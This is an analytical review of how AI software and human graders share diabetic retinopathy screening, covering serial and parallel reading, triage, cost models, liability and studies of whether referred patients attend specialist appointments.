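Explanations made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is because participants rarely found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain over the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.30, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.48), and explanations without feedback with a loss (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences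 between them could explain these results.

The idea is plausible for DR, but doctors get uneven feedback. A doctor who refers a patient may eventually hear what the specialist found, while one who wrongly clears a patient may hear nothing for a year or more. A clinic could supply the missing feedback by mixing photographs that already have adjudicated grades into the doctor's ordinary work and showing the correct grade afterward.

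The table lists the studies that measured a person, an algorithm and a team, plus the Taiwanese study, which measured only two of the three. Figures are accuracy unless the row gives another measure.

| Task | Person | Algorithm | Team | Did the team beat both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact DR grade, diseased eyes (Google) | 47.5% | 57.5% | 56.9% with grades, 61.5% with heatmap | Possibly with heatmaps, but within the margin of error |
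| Any DR, selected photographs (Djoumessi and colleagues) | 61.1% | 75% (fixed) | 75.8% with prediction, 78.6% with boxes | Not established |
| Referable DR, endocrinologists (Li and colleagues) | 91% sensitivity, 50% specificity | 91% sensitivity, 84% specificity | Not measured | Very unlikely |
| Glaucoma referral, optometrists (Gomez and colleagues) | 51% | 80% (fixed) | 60% | No |
| Knee scans, radiologists (Campagner and colleagues) | 76% | 80% | 77% | No |
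| Bowel growths, endoscopists (Campagner and colleagues) | 77% | 73% | 80% | Yes |

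## Dividing the work between algorithm and human graders

In most of these studies, the doctor saw the algorithm's output for every case and often overruled it when it was right. A programme can avoid some of those mistakes by splitting the cases between the algorithm and human graders. It can let the algorithm clear patients who seem healthy, have a person confirm the positive results, or send each photograph to whichever is less likely to misgrade it. A badly chosen split can still find fewer patients with retinopathy than a grader working alone.

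### Requiring agreement or accepting either flag

In serial reading, a programme refers a patient only if both the algorithm and a person find referable disease. Triage with a single human check is serial, because the person sees only the cases the algorithm flagged and can only confirm or remove each flag. In parallel reading, the programme refers the patient if either one finds referable disease.

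Suppose the algorithm has sensitivity $s_A$ and specificity $c_A$, the grader has $s_G$ and $c_G$, and their errors are independent. For serial reading,

$$\text{sensitivity} = s_A s_G, \qquad \text{specificity} = 1 - (1 - c_A)(1 - c_G)$$

and for parallel reading,

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - (1 - s_A)(1 - s_G), \qquad \text{specificity} = c_A c_G$$

In the Thai comparison of Google's algorithm with regional graders, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.96, compared with 0.74 and 0.98 for the graders. The table applies these realistic values to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have referable disease.

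| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diseased patients referred | Healthy patients referred | Cases a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 0.74 | 0.98 | 74 | 18 | 1,000 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.97 | 0.96 | 97 | 36 | 0 |
| Serial | 0.72 | 0.999 | 72 | 1 | 133 |
| Parallel | 0.99 | 0.94 | 99 | 53 | 867 |

Serial reading removes nearly all the false alarms but finds fewer patients than either the grader or the algorithm alone. The person who checks the 133 flagged cases dismisses 35 false alarms but also 25 true cases. Parallel reading finds two more patients than the algorithm alone, a small gain for 867 readings and 17 extra false alarms.

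Serial reading therefore needs a good confirming reader. One with a sensitivity of 0.95 would bring the total to 92 of the 100. The Thai figures also overstate the sensitivity of both the algorithm and the human graders. When the researchers adjusted for shared mistakes, the sensitivities fell to 0.86 and 0.61, and at those levels serial reading would catch only about 52.

### What happens when both make the same mistakes

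Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic, because a faint lesion is hard for both the algorithm and the grader to detect. The next table shows what happens if errors overlap. "Half" means that the grader misses half of the cases the algorithm misses, and that the algorithm also wrongly flags half of the grader's false alarms.

| Overlap | Serial sensitivity | Serial specificity | Parallel sensitivity | Parallel specificity |
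|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 0.718 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.941 |
| Half | 0.725 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.950 |
| Complete | 0.740 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.960 |

Overlap reduces the benefit of each method. With complete overlap, serial reading gives the same results as the grader alone, and parallel reading the same as the algorithm alone. Even half overlap raises the false alarms in serial reading from about one to nine per 900 healthy patients. Overlap also reduces the harm of each method, but serial reading still misses more than a quarter of the patients with disease.

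*AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence that software and human graders have difficulty with the same patients. The Stanford study compared IDx-DR with up to six human assessments of each patient. When the software agreed with a specialist's in-person examination, the human assessments agreed well with one another (a Fleiss kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the software and the examination disagreed, the kappa was 0.06, barely better than chance. A second reader is therefore least dependable on the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong.

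### Sending each photograph to the better reader

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treated the division of work as an optimization problem. An algorithm with a lower average error rate than doctors may still do worse on particular photographs. Let $S$ be the photographs left to the algorithm and $T$ those that people grade. The expected error on photograph $x$ is $g(x)$ for the algorithm and $f(x, k)$ for $k$ doctors, and the programme can afford $B$ gradings in total. The best division is the solution to

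$$\min \sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x, k_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B$$

Here is an invented example with three photographs and three gradings to spend. The entries are the chances of a wrong referral decision.

| Photograph | Algorithm | One doctor | Majority of three doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly healthy | 0 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |
| A few small lesions | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
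| Blurred, one doubtful lesion | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The expected number of errors is 0.34 if one doctor grades each photograph and 0.33 if the algorithm grades them all. Giving only the blurred photograph to a doctor lowers the total to 0.28, and using all three gradings on it lowers the total to 0.19. Most of the gain in this example comes from moving the doctors' time to the blurred photograph.

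Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks to estimate them. One predicted whether doctors would disagree about a photograph, and the other predicted whether the algorithm would be wrong. The researchers ranked the photographs by the difference between these estimates and gave the algorithm those on which it had the greatest estimated advantage. The test photographs had adjudicated grades as well as several independent grades from doctors, so they could simulate different numbers of doctors grading each photograph.

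Doctors were wrong about referral in roughly 5.5% of cases and the algorithm in 4%. The best division of photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, adding a third to the gain from using the algorithm alone. Doctors were less likely than the algorithm to be wrong on only about 5% of the photographs. When the researchers ranked photographs by true error rates instead of predicted ones, the gains were much larger, which suggests that predicting errors better would help more than slightly improving the grader.

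A much simpler rule for dividing the work also beat both the doctors and the algorithm. It uses $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the algorithm's probability of referable disease. This value is largest when $m$ is 0.5 and close to zero when the algorithm is nearly certain. Raghu and colleagues ranked photographs by this value alone and found that the algorithm made no errors on the 35% it was most certain about. With the two error-predicting networks, the error-free share was 44%.

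The error-free share matters if a health service considers a mistake by software worse than the same mistake by a doctor. If it counts each algorithm error double, the algorithm's 4% counts as 8%, and full automation looks worse than using doctors. The error-free photographs still add no errors, so the service should automate them anyway. However, the researchers could identify this group only because they had the correct grades. Zero errors in 700 photographs, for example, is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4%, and a national programme would clear hundreds of thousands of patients this way.

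The 3.5% is also somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried every possible split on the test photographs and reported the best result. The doctors in the simulation never saw the algorithm's grades, so over-reliance could not affect the result. A clinic would have to hide the grades from its doctors to prevent over-reliance in the same way.

*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), a companion paper, tries to identify patients whose photographs doctors will disagree about, because these patients have the most to gain from a second opinion. It compares training a network to grade photographs and then calculating the uncertainty of its grades with training a network to predict disagreement directly from the photograph. Direct prediction worked better. A grading network's uncertainty can differ from how much doctors disagree about a photograph.

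### How much reading triage saves

Ordinary triage divides the work more crudely than Raghu's approach. Heydon, Egan and colleagues (2021) ran EyeArt on photographs from 30,405 consecutive visits in three English programmes (*Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*). It flagged 15,091 visits, about half, including all 462 with R2 or R3 disease. It cleared 95 visits that counted as referable. Human graders had called the photographs ungradable in 78 of those, and the other 17 had mild retinopathy with suspected macular disease.

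The published counts allow a rough estimate of the work the software could save. England could use it to filter visits before they reach the first grader, or to replace the first grader. The estimate below leaves out arbitration and assumes that people recheck 10% of the visits the software clears and that a first grader's result usually matches the final grade.

| | First human reading | Second human reading | Total |
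|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 30,405 | about 11,200 | about 41,600 |
| Software as a filter | about 16,600 | about 9,200 | about 25,800 |
| Software replaces first grader | 0 | about 16,600 | about 16,600 |

Replacing the first grader saves the most readings overall, about 60%, but increases the second graders' work by nearly half. Second graders are the more experienced staff, so a programme that is short of them might do better using the algorithm as a filter. Heydon and colleagues note that their earlier cost analysis had favored replacement.

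Rechecking a random 10% of the visits the software clears measures its error rate but finds few of the patients it missed. Of the 17 patients with macular disease whom EyeArt cleared, such a check would find one or two. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025), in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*, suggest rechecking a larger share when a programme first introduces the software, as programmes already do for trainee graders.

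A more recent study, *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, had a similar result. Its software, DAIRET, cleared 74% of 1,051 patients screened between April and December 2025 and missed none of the 25 with referable disease. With only 25 cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. All 25 had moderate disease, so the study did not test how well DAIRET detects severe or proliferative DR.

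### Confirming the positives in Lingtou

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Screening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Semi-automated Deep Learning Algorithm Assisted Approach*, applied triage to existing photographs from the Lingtou Eye Cohort, a long-term study of government employees in southern China. An algorithm checked every photograph for retinopathy graded R2 or worse. Human graders then regraded the positives, the other photographs of the same patients and a random sample of the negatives.

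At the start of the cohort, the algorithm flagged 480 of 33,115 photographs. Graders confirmed 191 of them and found seven more cases among the 2,124 negatives they checked, which gives a sensitivity of 97%. But they left nearly 30,000 negatives unchecked. If one in 1,500 of those showed referable disease, the algorithm would have missed about 20 more cases and its sensitivity would be about 88%. In the photographs from later years, the measured sensitivity was 85%.

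Very few of the false alarms were mild retinopathy. Of the 289, 102 showed damage from severe short-sightedness, 80 were normal eyes with marks or glare in the photograph, and 28 showed age-related macular degeneration. A person can see at a glance that most of these are not DR, so a human check is well suited to them. But some of these patients need an eye doctor for another reason, and a programme that refers patients only for DR might send them home.

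Wang and colleagues estimate that triage reduced the cost of grading 88,363 later photographs by 90%, from $15,202 to $1,544. The saving is what people would have been paid to grade the roughly 90% of photographs they no longer graded. The estimate leaves out the software, and a commercial license could easily cost more than the $13,658 saved over seven years. The 90% reduction is also unusually large because only 12% of the participants had diabetes. The algorithm flagged under 2% of the photographs, compared with half of the visits in Heydon's English study.

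### Confirming the positives at Stanford

Seven clinics in Stanford's screening programme replaced remote reading by retina specialists with IDx-DR for a year. Medical assistants photographed patients' retinas without dilating drops. The software rejected the photographs from 446 of 1,222 visits as unreadable and flagged about 147 of the rest. Both groups needed an eye appointment, so using the software alone meant referring nearly half of the patients, three-quarters of them because their photographs were unreadable.

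Dow and colleagues simulated a specialist's check to test what it would add, using 80 patients who had a readable photograph and a later in-person examination. The simulated check did not affect anyone's care.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR alone | 95.5% | 60.3% |
| Consensus of retina specialists reading the photographs | 69.5% | 96.9% |
| IDx-DR, then one specialist rereads the positives | 95.5% | 98.2% |

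The row for the specialists' consensus comes from a larger, overlapping group of 122. In the combined workflow, the specialist dismissed 22 of the software's 23 false alarms and kept all 21 correct flags.

That is much better than the serial formula predicts, since multiplying the two sensitivities gives about 66%. The specialist who reread the positives was the most experienced, which could explain some of the difference, but other published details do not fit. Dow and colleagues describe five patients with disease whom the software flagged and the consensus cleared, yet they report that the consensus differed from the single specialist in only two of the 80 cases. If the specialist had cleared even three of those five, sensitivity would have been 82%. The patients who came for an examination were also not a random sample, and one author owned stock in the software's maker.

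The evidence for having people read the rejected photographs is stronger, because it comes from hundreds of visits. One specialist could interpret 88% of these photographs, and a consensus of specialists considered 78% readable. At the 88% rate, about 50 of the 446 patients would still need an appointment because the specialist couldn't read their photographs. A doctor managed to examine 35 eyes that neither the software nor the specialist could read from photographs, and three had referable disease, so these patients do need the appointment.

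### What each arrangement costs

Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, modeled the cost of screening the 39,006 patients in Singapore's programme in 2015. Human grading cost $77 per patient per year, autonomous software $66, and software with people rereading the positives $62. They estimated that the last arrangement would save the Singapore health system $489,000 a year, roughly 20% of the screening budget.

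Triage was the cheapest option despite its extra step, because that step avoids specialist visits. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) gives the assumed specificities as 81.8% for autonomous software, 99.6% for triage and 99.2% for human grading. Of every 1,000 patients without referable disease, the autonomous system would therefore send 182 to a specialist, triage four and human graders eight. A later review, *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening*, reports that the autonomous system's specificity affected the cost difference more than anything else in the model, so a somewhat more specific algorithm could make autonomous use the cheapest.

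The cost model's weakest assumption is that sensitivity is 89.9% in all three arrangements. For triage, this implies that the graders who reread the positives never dismiss a real case. If they missed 10% of the real cases the algorithm flagged, sensitivity would fall to about 81%. Because the model compares only costs, it would not include this loss, and triage's $4 advantage over autonomous use may come with more missed disease.

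The results of other cost studies also depend heavily on assumptions about human graders. Leigh and colleagues reviewed 18 of these studies, most of which favored the software. One exception, from Shanghai, gave the software little chance of coming out ahead because it assumed that retinal experts reading photographs remotely were always right and cost $10.10 per patient, compared with $9.60 for the software.

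### England's decision

Portugal and Scotland already use software for first grading, but the rest of the UK relies on people. Under a 2024 proposal to the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, software would replace the first grader in England. Human second graders would check every flagged or ungradable case and 10% of the others.

The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), concludes that there is enough evidence to try automated grading in the working service but not enough to adopt it. It judges three of the eight systems in the London study (EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC) to be as sensitive as human graders across age and ethnic groups. All three were less specific than human graders, and NEC flagged nearly three-quarters of visits, so the systems sensitive enough to be considered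 safe generally save the least work.

The reviewers found no UK cost analysis published since 2020 and no study that had tested the whole proposed arrangement, with software first, then a second grader, then arbitration. Such a study matters because the extra flags may change how second graders work. Macdonald and colleagues warn that anchoring could make second graders more inclined to find disease in flagged photographs, which would send false alarms on to the hospitals that triage should protect. Hiding the software's result might prevent anchoring, but the grader would still know that most of the remaining cases had been flagged. Second graders who dismiss hundreds of false flags a day could also begin to dismiss real ones.

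The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) announced a consultation that closed on August 3, 2026. At that point, the committee still did not recommend automated grading. A trial in the screening service seems the right next step, since more retrospective comparisons of software with first graders would not show how second graders respond to the software.

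### Who answers for an error

When an autonomous device makes an error, no doctor has misjudged the case. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it. Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, has said it does both when clinics use the device as labeled. The clinic remains responsible for choosing suitable patients, taking the photographs properly and acting on the result.

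It is less clear what the maker owes a patient whose disease the device misses while working correctly. IDx-DR had 87% sensitivity in its trial, so it will miss about one in eight patients with referable disease. A patient who loses sight after such a miss may find it hard to show that anyone was at fault.

A human check moves responsibility to the person who makes it. A specialist who dismisses a flag has overruled a recorded warning, and one who worries about being sued may keep doubtful flags. Keeping them protects patients with disease but loses some of the specificity the check was meant to add. Dow and colleagues noted in 2023 that the FDA had not authorized any diagnostic device for this kind of combined reading of medical images. A clinic that adds the check is therefore not using the device as the FDA reviewed it, and the maker's promise may not cover the result.

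Macdonald and colleagues list liability among the issues that accompany adoption. When a public programme uses an algorithm for triage, it chooses the software, the threshold and the share of negatives to recheck, so it is the natural party to hold responsible for a patient whose images nobody checked. In assistive use, the doctor who signs the report is responsible, as with any other test.

Dow and colleagues suggest that the public judges a machine's error more harshly than the same error by a person, much as it does with self-driving cars, and that IDx-DR's makers may have chosen a cautious threshold to avoid such blame. If so, some healthy patients are sent to unnecessary appointments as a result.

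US payment also differs between the arrangements. Since 2021, automated analysis of retinal photographs at the point of care has had its own billing code, separate from the one for a physician's remote reading. One cost study in Leigh and colleagues' review put the payment for automated analysis at $33. Another, from 2020, assumed a charge of $25 per patient and up to $13,000 for the system, and concluded that clinics had little financial reason to adopt it. At those figures, a clinic would keep $8 per patient and need about 1,600 screenings to recover $13,000, not counting staff costs. The 20 Mass General Brigham clinics averaged about 200 each. A clinic that also wanted a specialist to reread the positives would probably have to pay for that itself, although this rereading made triage the cheapest arrangement in Singapore's model.

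## Whether patients reach a specialist after an algorithm's result

A referral does nothing for a patient who never goes to the appointment. In a screening programme, the share of people with referable DR who see a specialist is roughly

$$\text{share examined} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{attendance}$$

where attendance is the share of correctly referred patients who go. Suppose a system has 85% sensitivity and 40% of the patients it refers attend. A specialist then examines 34 of every 100 people with referable disease. Raising sensitivity to 95% would add four people, while raising attendance to 60% would add 17. Where attendance is low, a programme can gain more from getting patients to the clinic than from buying a more accurate system.

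### Why patients do not come

From 2010 to 2020, a mobile team photographed patients at diabetes clinics in the Kilimanjaro region of Tanzania. A trainee ophthalmologist graded the photographs at the referral hospital, usually a few weeks later, and staff then told patients by text message or phone whether they needed to come in. Only 42% of those referred with possibly sight-threatening disease came in. This figure is from *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024), the protocol for a trial meant to improve it.

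Some patients probably never heard their result, because Tanzania has no widely available postal service and many older and poorer people have little or no access to a phone. Lack of knowledge may be another reason patients didn't attend. *Reasons for poor follow-up of diabetic retinopathy patients after screening in Tanzania* (Mtuya, Cleland and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 300 of the programme's patients. Those who knew that DR can be treated, and who knew where the hospital was, were more likely to attend. The study was cross-sectional, meaning it recorded everything at one time, so the link could partly run the other way, with patients learning where the hospital was by going there.

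Software that grades the photographs during the visit solves the first problem because staff no longer have to find the patient again. They can also try to address the second problem in person. Both benefits are possible even if the software is no more accurate than the resident.

### The Tanzanian trial

Cleland's group, which also ran the comparison of four commercial systems in Tanzania, published the trial's results in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2026. The researchers enrolled 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. The protocol excluded anyone who was already attending the central eye clinic or had received a diabetic eye examination in the previous year.

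After each participant consented, a researcher opened the next in a series of sealed envelopes to learn their group. A photographer widened everyone's pupils with drops and took two photographs of each eye. In one group, SELENA+ graded the photographs on the spot, and a member of the screening team explained the result face to face. In the other group, a resident graded the photographs at the hospital as before, and patients typically got their results by phone two to four weeks later. The researchers chose SELENA+ because it was the only system they reviewed that had regulatory approval, worked offline and with different cameras, and had evidence from an African population.

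Patients and screening staff necessarily knew which group each patient was in, but the assistant who recorded attendance at the hospital did not. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, lists three charities as funders.

The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* gives the main results.

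| | SELENA+ and immediate counselling | Resident's grade and later phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Attended within eight weeks, of those with referable disease | 35.9% | 18.2% |
| Average time from screening to attendance | 10.9 days | 36.9 days |

The difference in attendance is 17.7 percentage points. The researchers had planned for about 266 people with referable disease in each group. With groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 25 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

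Better detection by the software probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it. Graders from the English screening programme decided afterward who had truly had referable disease, and the researchers counted all of those people, including any whom the software or the resident had wrongly cleared. Someone the resident missed got no referral and so counts as a non-attender. In the group's separate accuracy test, SELENA+ caught about 92% of referable cases. If it did as well here, about 39% of the patients it correctly flagged attended. For better detection to explain the whole gap, the residents would have had to catch only about 47% of cases. That is low, though the graders in one Thai region did worse.

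The eight-week limit also favors the software somewhat, because a patient who hears after four weeks has only four left to arrange the journey, while one who hears immediately has all eight. Cleland and colleagues chose eight weeks because a shorter period would have been more unfair to the phone group, and they thought later visits would have less to do with the screening result. The 26-day difference in average waiting time is about as long as the usual delay in getting a result, so the two groups may have traveled about equally promptly once they knew. A delay of a few weeks matters little for most moderate disease but can matter a good deal when new vessels are growing.

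The result is still the best evidence that software can bring more patients to a specialist. But nearly two-thirds of the people with referable disease in the group with higher attendance had not reached the clinic after eight weeks. The researchers had hoped to raise attendance from 42% to 56%, and even that group fell well short of the target. The 42% covers only patients who had been referred, so it is not directly comparable with 18.2%. The trial was also too small to show whether more patients received treatment or kept their sight.

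### Whether the counselling did the work

The two groups differed in who graded their photographs and also in how and when staff spoke to them. Staff used the same script for both groups, which the researchers had based on discussions with local patients. It explained what DR is, how referral works and that safe and effective treatments exist. One group heard it in person on the day, and the other heard it by phone weeks later, if the call got through. The International Centre for Eye Health says these differences in timing and delivery may partly explain the difference in attendance.

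The trial compares two whole pathways, which is the right comparison for Tanzania's health ministry because it has to choose between them and has committed to using AI in several regions. The comparison is less useful for working out what the software contributed. A nurse trained to grade photographs on the spot could have given the same immediate counselling, if enough such nurses existed. Staff could also tell every patient, when taking the photograph, that diabetic retinopathy is treatable and where the hospital is. That would cost very little and need no software, but the trial did not test it.

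An earlier trial in Rwanda, RAIDERS, came closer to testing the effect of timing alone. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake*, Mathenge, Whitestone and colleagues screened 827 people with the same software and randomized only the 275 it flagged for referral. One group got the software's result immediately, with a color-coded report. The other got referral advice by text message and phone three to five days later, after human grading.

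In the immediate group, 70 of 136 people (51.5%) attended, compared with 55 of 139 (39.6%) in the delayed group. The odds ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.61). The difference was barely statistically significant, and one fewer attendee in the immediate group would have raised the p-value from 0.048 to about 0.06. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, patients in the immediate group also came sooner, and older people, men and rural residents were more likely to attend.

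The gain was smaller in Rwanda (12 points) than in Tanzania (18 points), as one would expect if timing were only part of the effect. But the wait was days in Rwanda and weeks in Tanzania, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a shorter delay from that of counselling. The eye charity Orbis owns the software, Cybersight AI, and employed several of the trial's researchers.

### Young people in Baltimore

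The ACCESS trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), tested whether an eye examination by software in a diabetes clinic works better than telling patients to arrange one elsewhere. It enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two Johns Hopkins sites. None had known diabetic eye disease, and none had had an eye examination in the previous six months. The software, IDx-DR, examined half of them during the visit, without dilating drops. The others got a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered and a handout on how to arrange it.

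| | IDx-DR in the clinic | Referral and education |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 81 | 82 |
| Completed a diabetic eye examination within six months | 81 (100%) | 18 (22%) |
| Flagged by the software | 25 | not applicable |
| Flagged participants who then saw an eye care provider | 16 of 25 (64%) | not applicable |

The design nearly guaranteed the first result, because the participants were examined at the visit where they enrolled. It is still a benefit, since most of the other group had no examination.

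Wolf and colleagues also compare the 64% (95% confidence interval 43% to 81%) with the 22% (14% to 32%) and conclude that the software improved follow-through. That comparison is much weaker, because the 64% covers only young people whom the software had told they had eye disease, while the 22% covers everyone in the other group, most of whom presumably had healthy eyes and no particular reason to worry. Randomization made the two full groups alike, but the researchers then compared a selected part of one with the whole of the other. Eye care providers saw 16 flagged participants from one group and 18 participants from the other, so the software mainly changed which young people saw a specialist rather than how many.

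The FDA has not cleared IDx-DR for people under 22, so a retina specialist checked every photograph. The specialist estimated the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. At those rates, about 15 of the 25 young people (out of 81) who were told they had diabetic eye disease probably did not have it.

In ACCESS, Wolf and colleagues expected about 60% of the referral group to complete an examination after the scripted education, up from 49% at the clinic before the software arrived, but only 22% did. Explaining in person why an examination matters was evidently not enough for these patients. A personal result may motivate patients in a way that general advice does not, which would also help explain the Tanzanian result. But American teenagers, who have to fit in another appointment and often need a parent to drive them, may respond to advice quite differently from Tanzanian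 adults.

Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes IDx-DR, was one of the researchers. Some participants had used the software in an earlier study and may have been more willing than most to accept it.

### The Oxford review

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies of referral attendance published before the Tanzanian trial. Referred patients in the software groups were 1.89 times as likely to attend (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), and their attendance was 24 percentage points higher (13 to 35). The review describes this as one extra completed referral for about every four patients screened, but the 24 points apply only to patients who were referred, a much smaller number.

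The table shows each study's attendance figures and the reviewers' judgement of its risk of bias. The ratio is the first attendance figure divided by the second.

| Study | Comparison group | With software | Comparison | Ratio | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people (ACCESS) | Everyone referred for a first examination | 64% | 22% | 2.9 | Low |
| US, primary care | Everyone referred, from earlier records | 55.4% | 18.7% | 3.0 | Serious |
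| US, Stanford | Remote human reading, earlier period | 35.5% | 12.0% | 3.0 | Serious |
| China | Human grading, previous six weeks | 77.8% | 58.4% | 1.3 | Low to moderate |
| Rwanda (RAIDERS) | Delayed result, randomized | 51.5% | 39.6% | 1.3 | Low |
| Thailand | Human grading, alternate weeks | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | 1.2 to 1.3 | Serious |

The review gives two different figures for the Thai comparison group.

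All six studies favored the software, but the pooled figure of 1.89 is not close to any single result. The three American studies found roughly a threefold increase, and the other three found an increase of a fifth to a third. Leigh and colleagues estimate that 92% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies, not chance. They rate the evidence as low certainty, partly because of this variation and partly because studies that found no benefit may have gone unpublished.

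They attribute the larger gains to places where attendance was already poor, and recommend the software most strongly there. This is plausible, since a clinic where three-quarters of patients already attend has little room to improve. But in two of the three studies with the largest gains, the comparison group had been referred without any screening, as in ACCESS. People who know they have signs of disease have more reason to go, however those signs were found. The "low" rating for ACCESS seems generous for this outcome, given how the researchers selected the 25 participants.

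Several studies added other help alongside the software. In the American primary care study, someone phoned patients within two weeks to schedule a specialist appointment. The Thai clinics sent automatic text reminders, and the Chinese clinics gave patients advice on treating their diabetes. Any of these could raise attendance on its own. The length of follow-up, which ranged from two weeks to a year, can also change measured attendance considerably. In the American primary care study, attendance was 32.6% after three months and 55.4% after twelve.

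Among the studies that screened both groups, the Tanzanian ratio of 1.97 is higher than those from Rwanda, China and Thailand but lower than the 3.0 from Stanford. It is probably a better guide than the pooled estimate to what a poor region with delayed results could expect. Leigh and colleagues call for factorial trials, in which researchers vary each part of the package separately. A useful one would randomly assign clinics to give results either immediately or later, and patients within each group of clinics to either in-person counselling or a printed sheet. If the sheet worked as well as the counselling, much of the staff time in the Tanzanian pathway would be unnecessary.

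### African American patients at Johns Hopkins

Average attendance can rise while the patients at greatest risk still stay away. African Americans have been less likely than other Americans to have annual screening and more likely to arrive with severe DR. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins primary care sites. Primary care providers referred some of them to the hospital's eye institute. Autonomous software examined others, who were referred if the result was positive or the photographs were unusable.

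The software programme was associated with more African American patients reaching specialist eye care (p = 0.02). The patients were not randomized, so the researchers used inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to be in their group. This makes the two groups more alike on recorded characteristics, which here included social circumstances and clinical measurements. The method cannot correct for differences missing from the records, such as how much a clinic emphasized eye care.

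Leong and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and advise caution. As in ACCESS, patients with a positive result also had a stronger reason to attend than those with a routine referral, which weakens the comparison. In ACCESS, flagged participants who did not follow up were more often Black and more often had Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, but there were only nine of them and the difference could easily be chance. Putting the camera in the primary care clinic clearly makes the first examination easier for these patients, but the evidence that it also gets them to a specialist is suggestive at best.

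### False positives where specialists are few

The methods that bring more patients with the disease to a hospital also bring more who were wrongly flagged. These patients hear the same script, including the assurance that treatment works, and may be just as willing to travel.

The size of this problem depends mainly on specificity. Cleland and colleagues assumed in their plan that 225 of every 1,000 people screened (22.5%) would have referable disease. SELENA+ had 72.9% specificity in the Tanzanian accuracy test and 89.0% in an earlier study in Zambia. The table is based on the assumptions that SELENA+ flags 92% of referable cases and that 39% of all flagged patients attend, whether or not they have referable disease.

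| Per 1,000 people screened | Specificity 72.9% | Specificity 89.0% |
|---|---|---|
| People with referable disease who attend | 81 | 81 |
| People without it whom the software flags | 210 | 85 |
| People without it who attend | 82 | 33 |

At the lower specificity, half of the clinic's new patients would not have needed to come. Some would have come anyway, because residents also make false referrals. Cleland and colleagues planned to count false-positive visits in both groups, a number that matters as much to the hospital as the attendance rate.

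*Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera* tested the EyerMaps software in primary care. The software flagged all 17 patients with referable disease but also 46 of the 109 without it, so only 27% of the patients it flagged had the disease. Because the study included only 17 such patients, the software's true sensitivity could be as low as about 80%.

In the Kilimanjaro programme, the same few people often screened patients, followed them up and treated them. Software saves them the time they spent grading photographs, but an unnecessary examination takes longer than grading one patient's photographs. It also requires the patient to make the kind of journey that worried the Thai nurses.

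Whether the software reduces or increases specialists' workload depends on what the clinics did before. *Oman turns to AI to tackle diabetes-related blindness* (Subash, 2026) reports that a national programme has screened more than 43,000 patients and sent about 30% of them for specialist examination. It also cites the health ministry's report that waiting lists at specialist eye clinics have fallen by 87%. Referring 30% of patients could shorten the lists if the clinics used to examine most people with diabetes, because the system would then remove up to 700 appointments for every 1,000 patients. In a district that had no screening, the same system would create 300 new ones. The Omani figures come from the ministry running the programme and have no comparison group, so other changes may also have shortened the lists.

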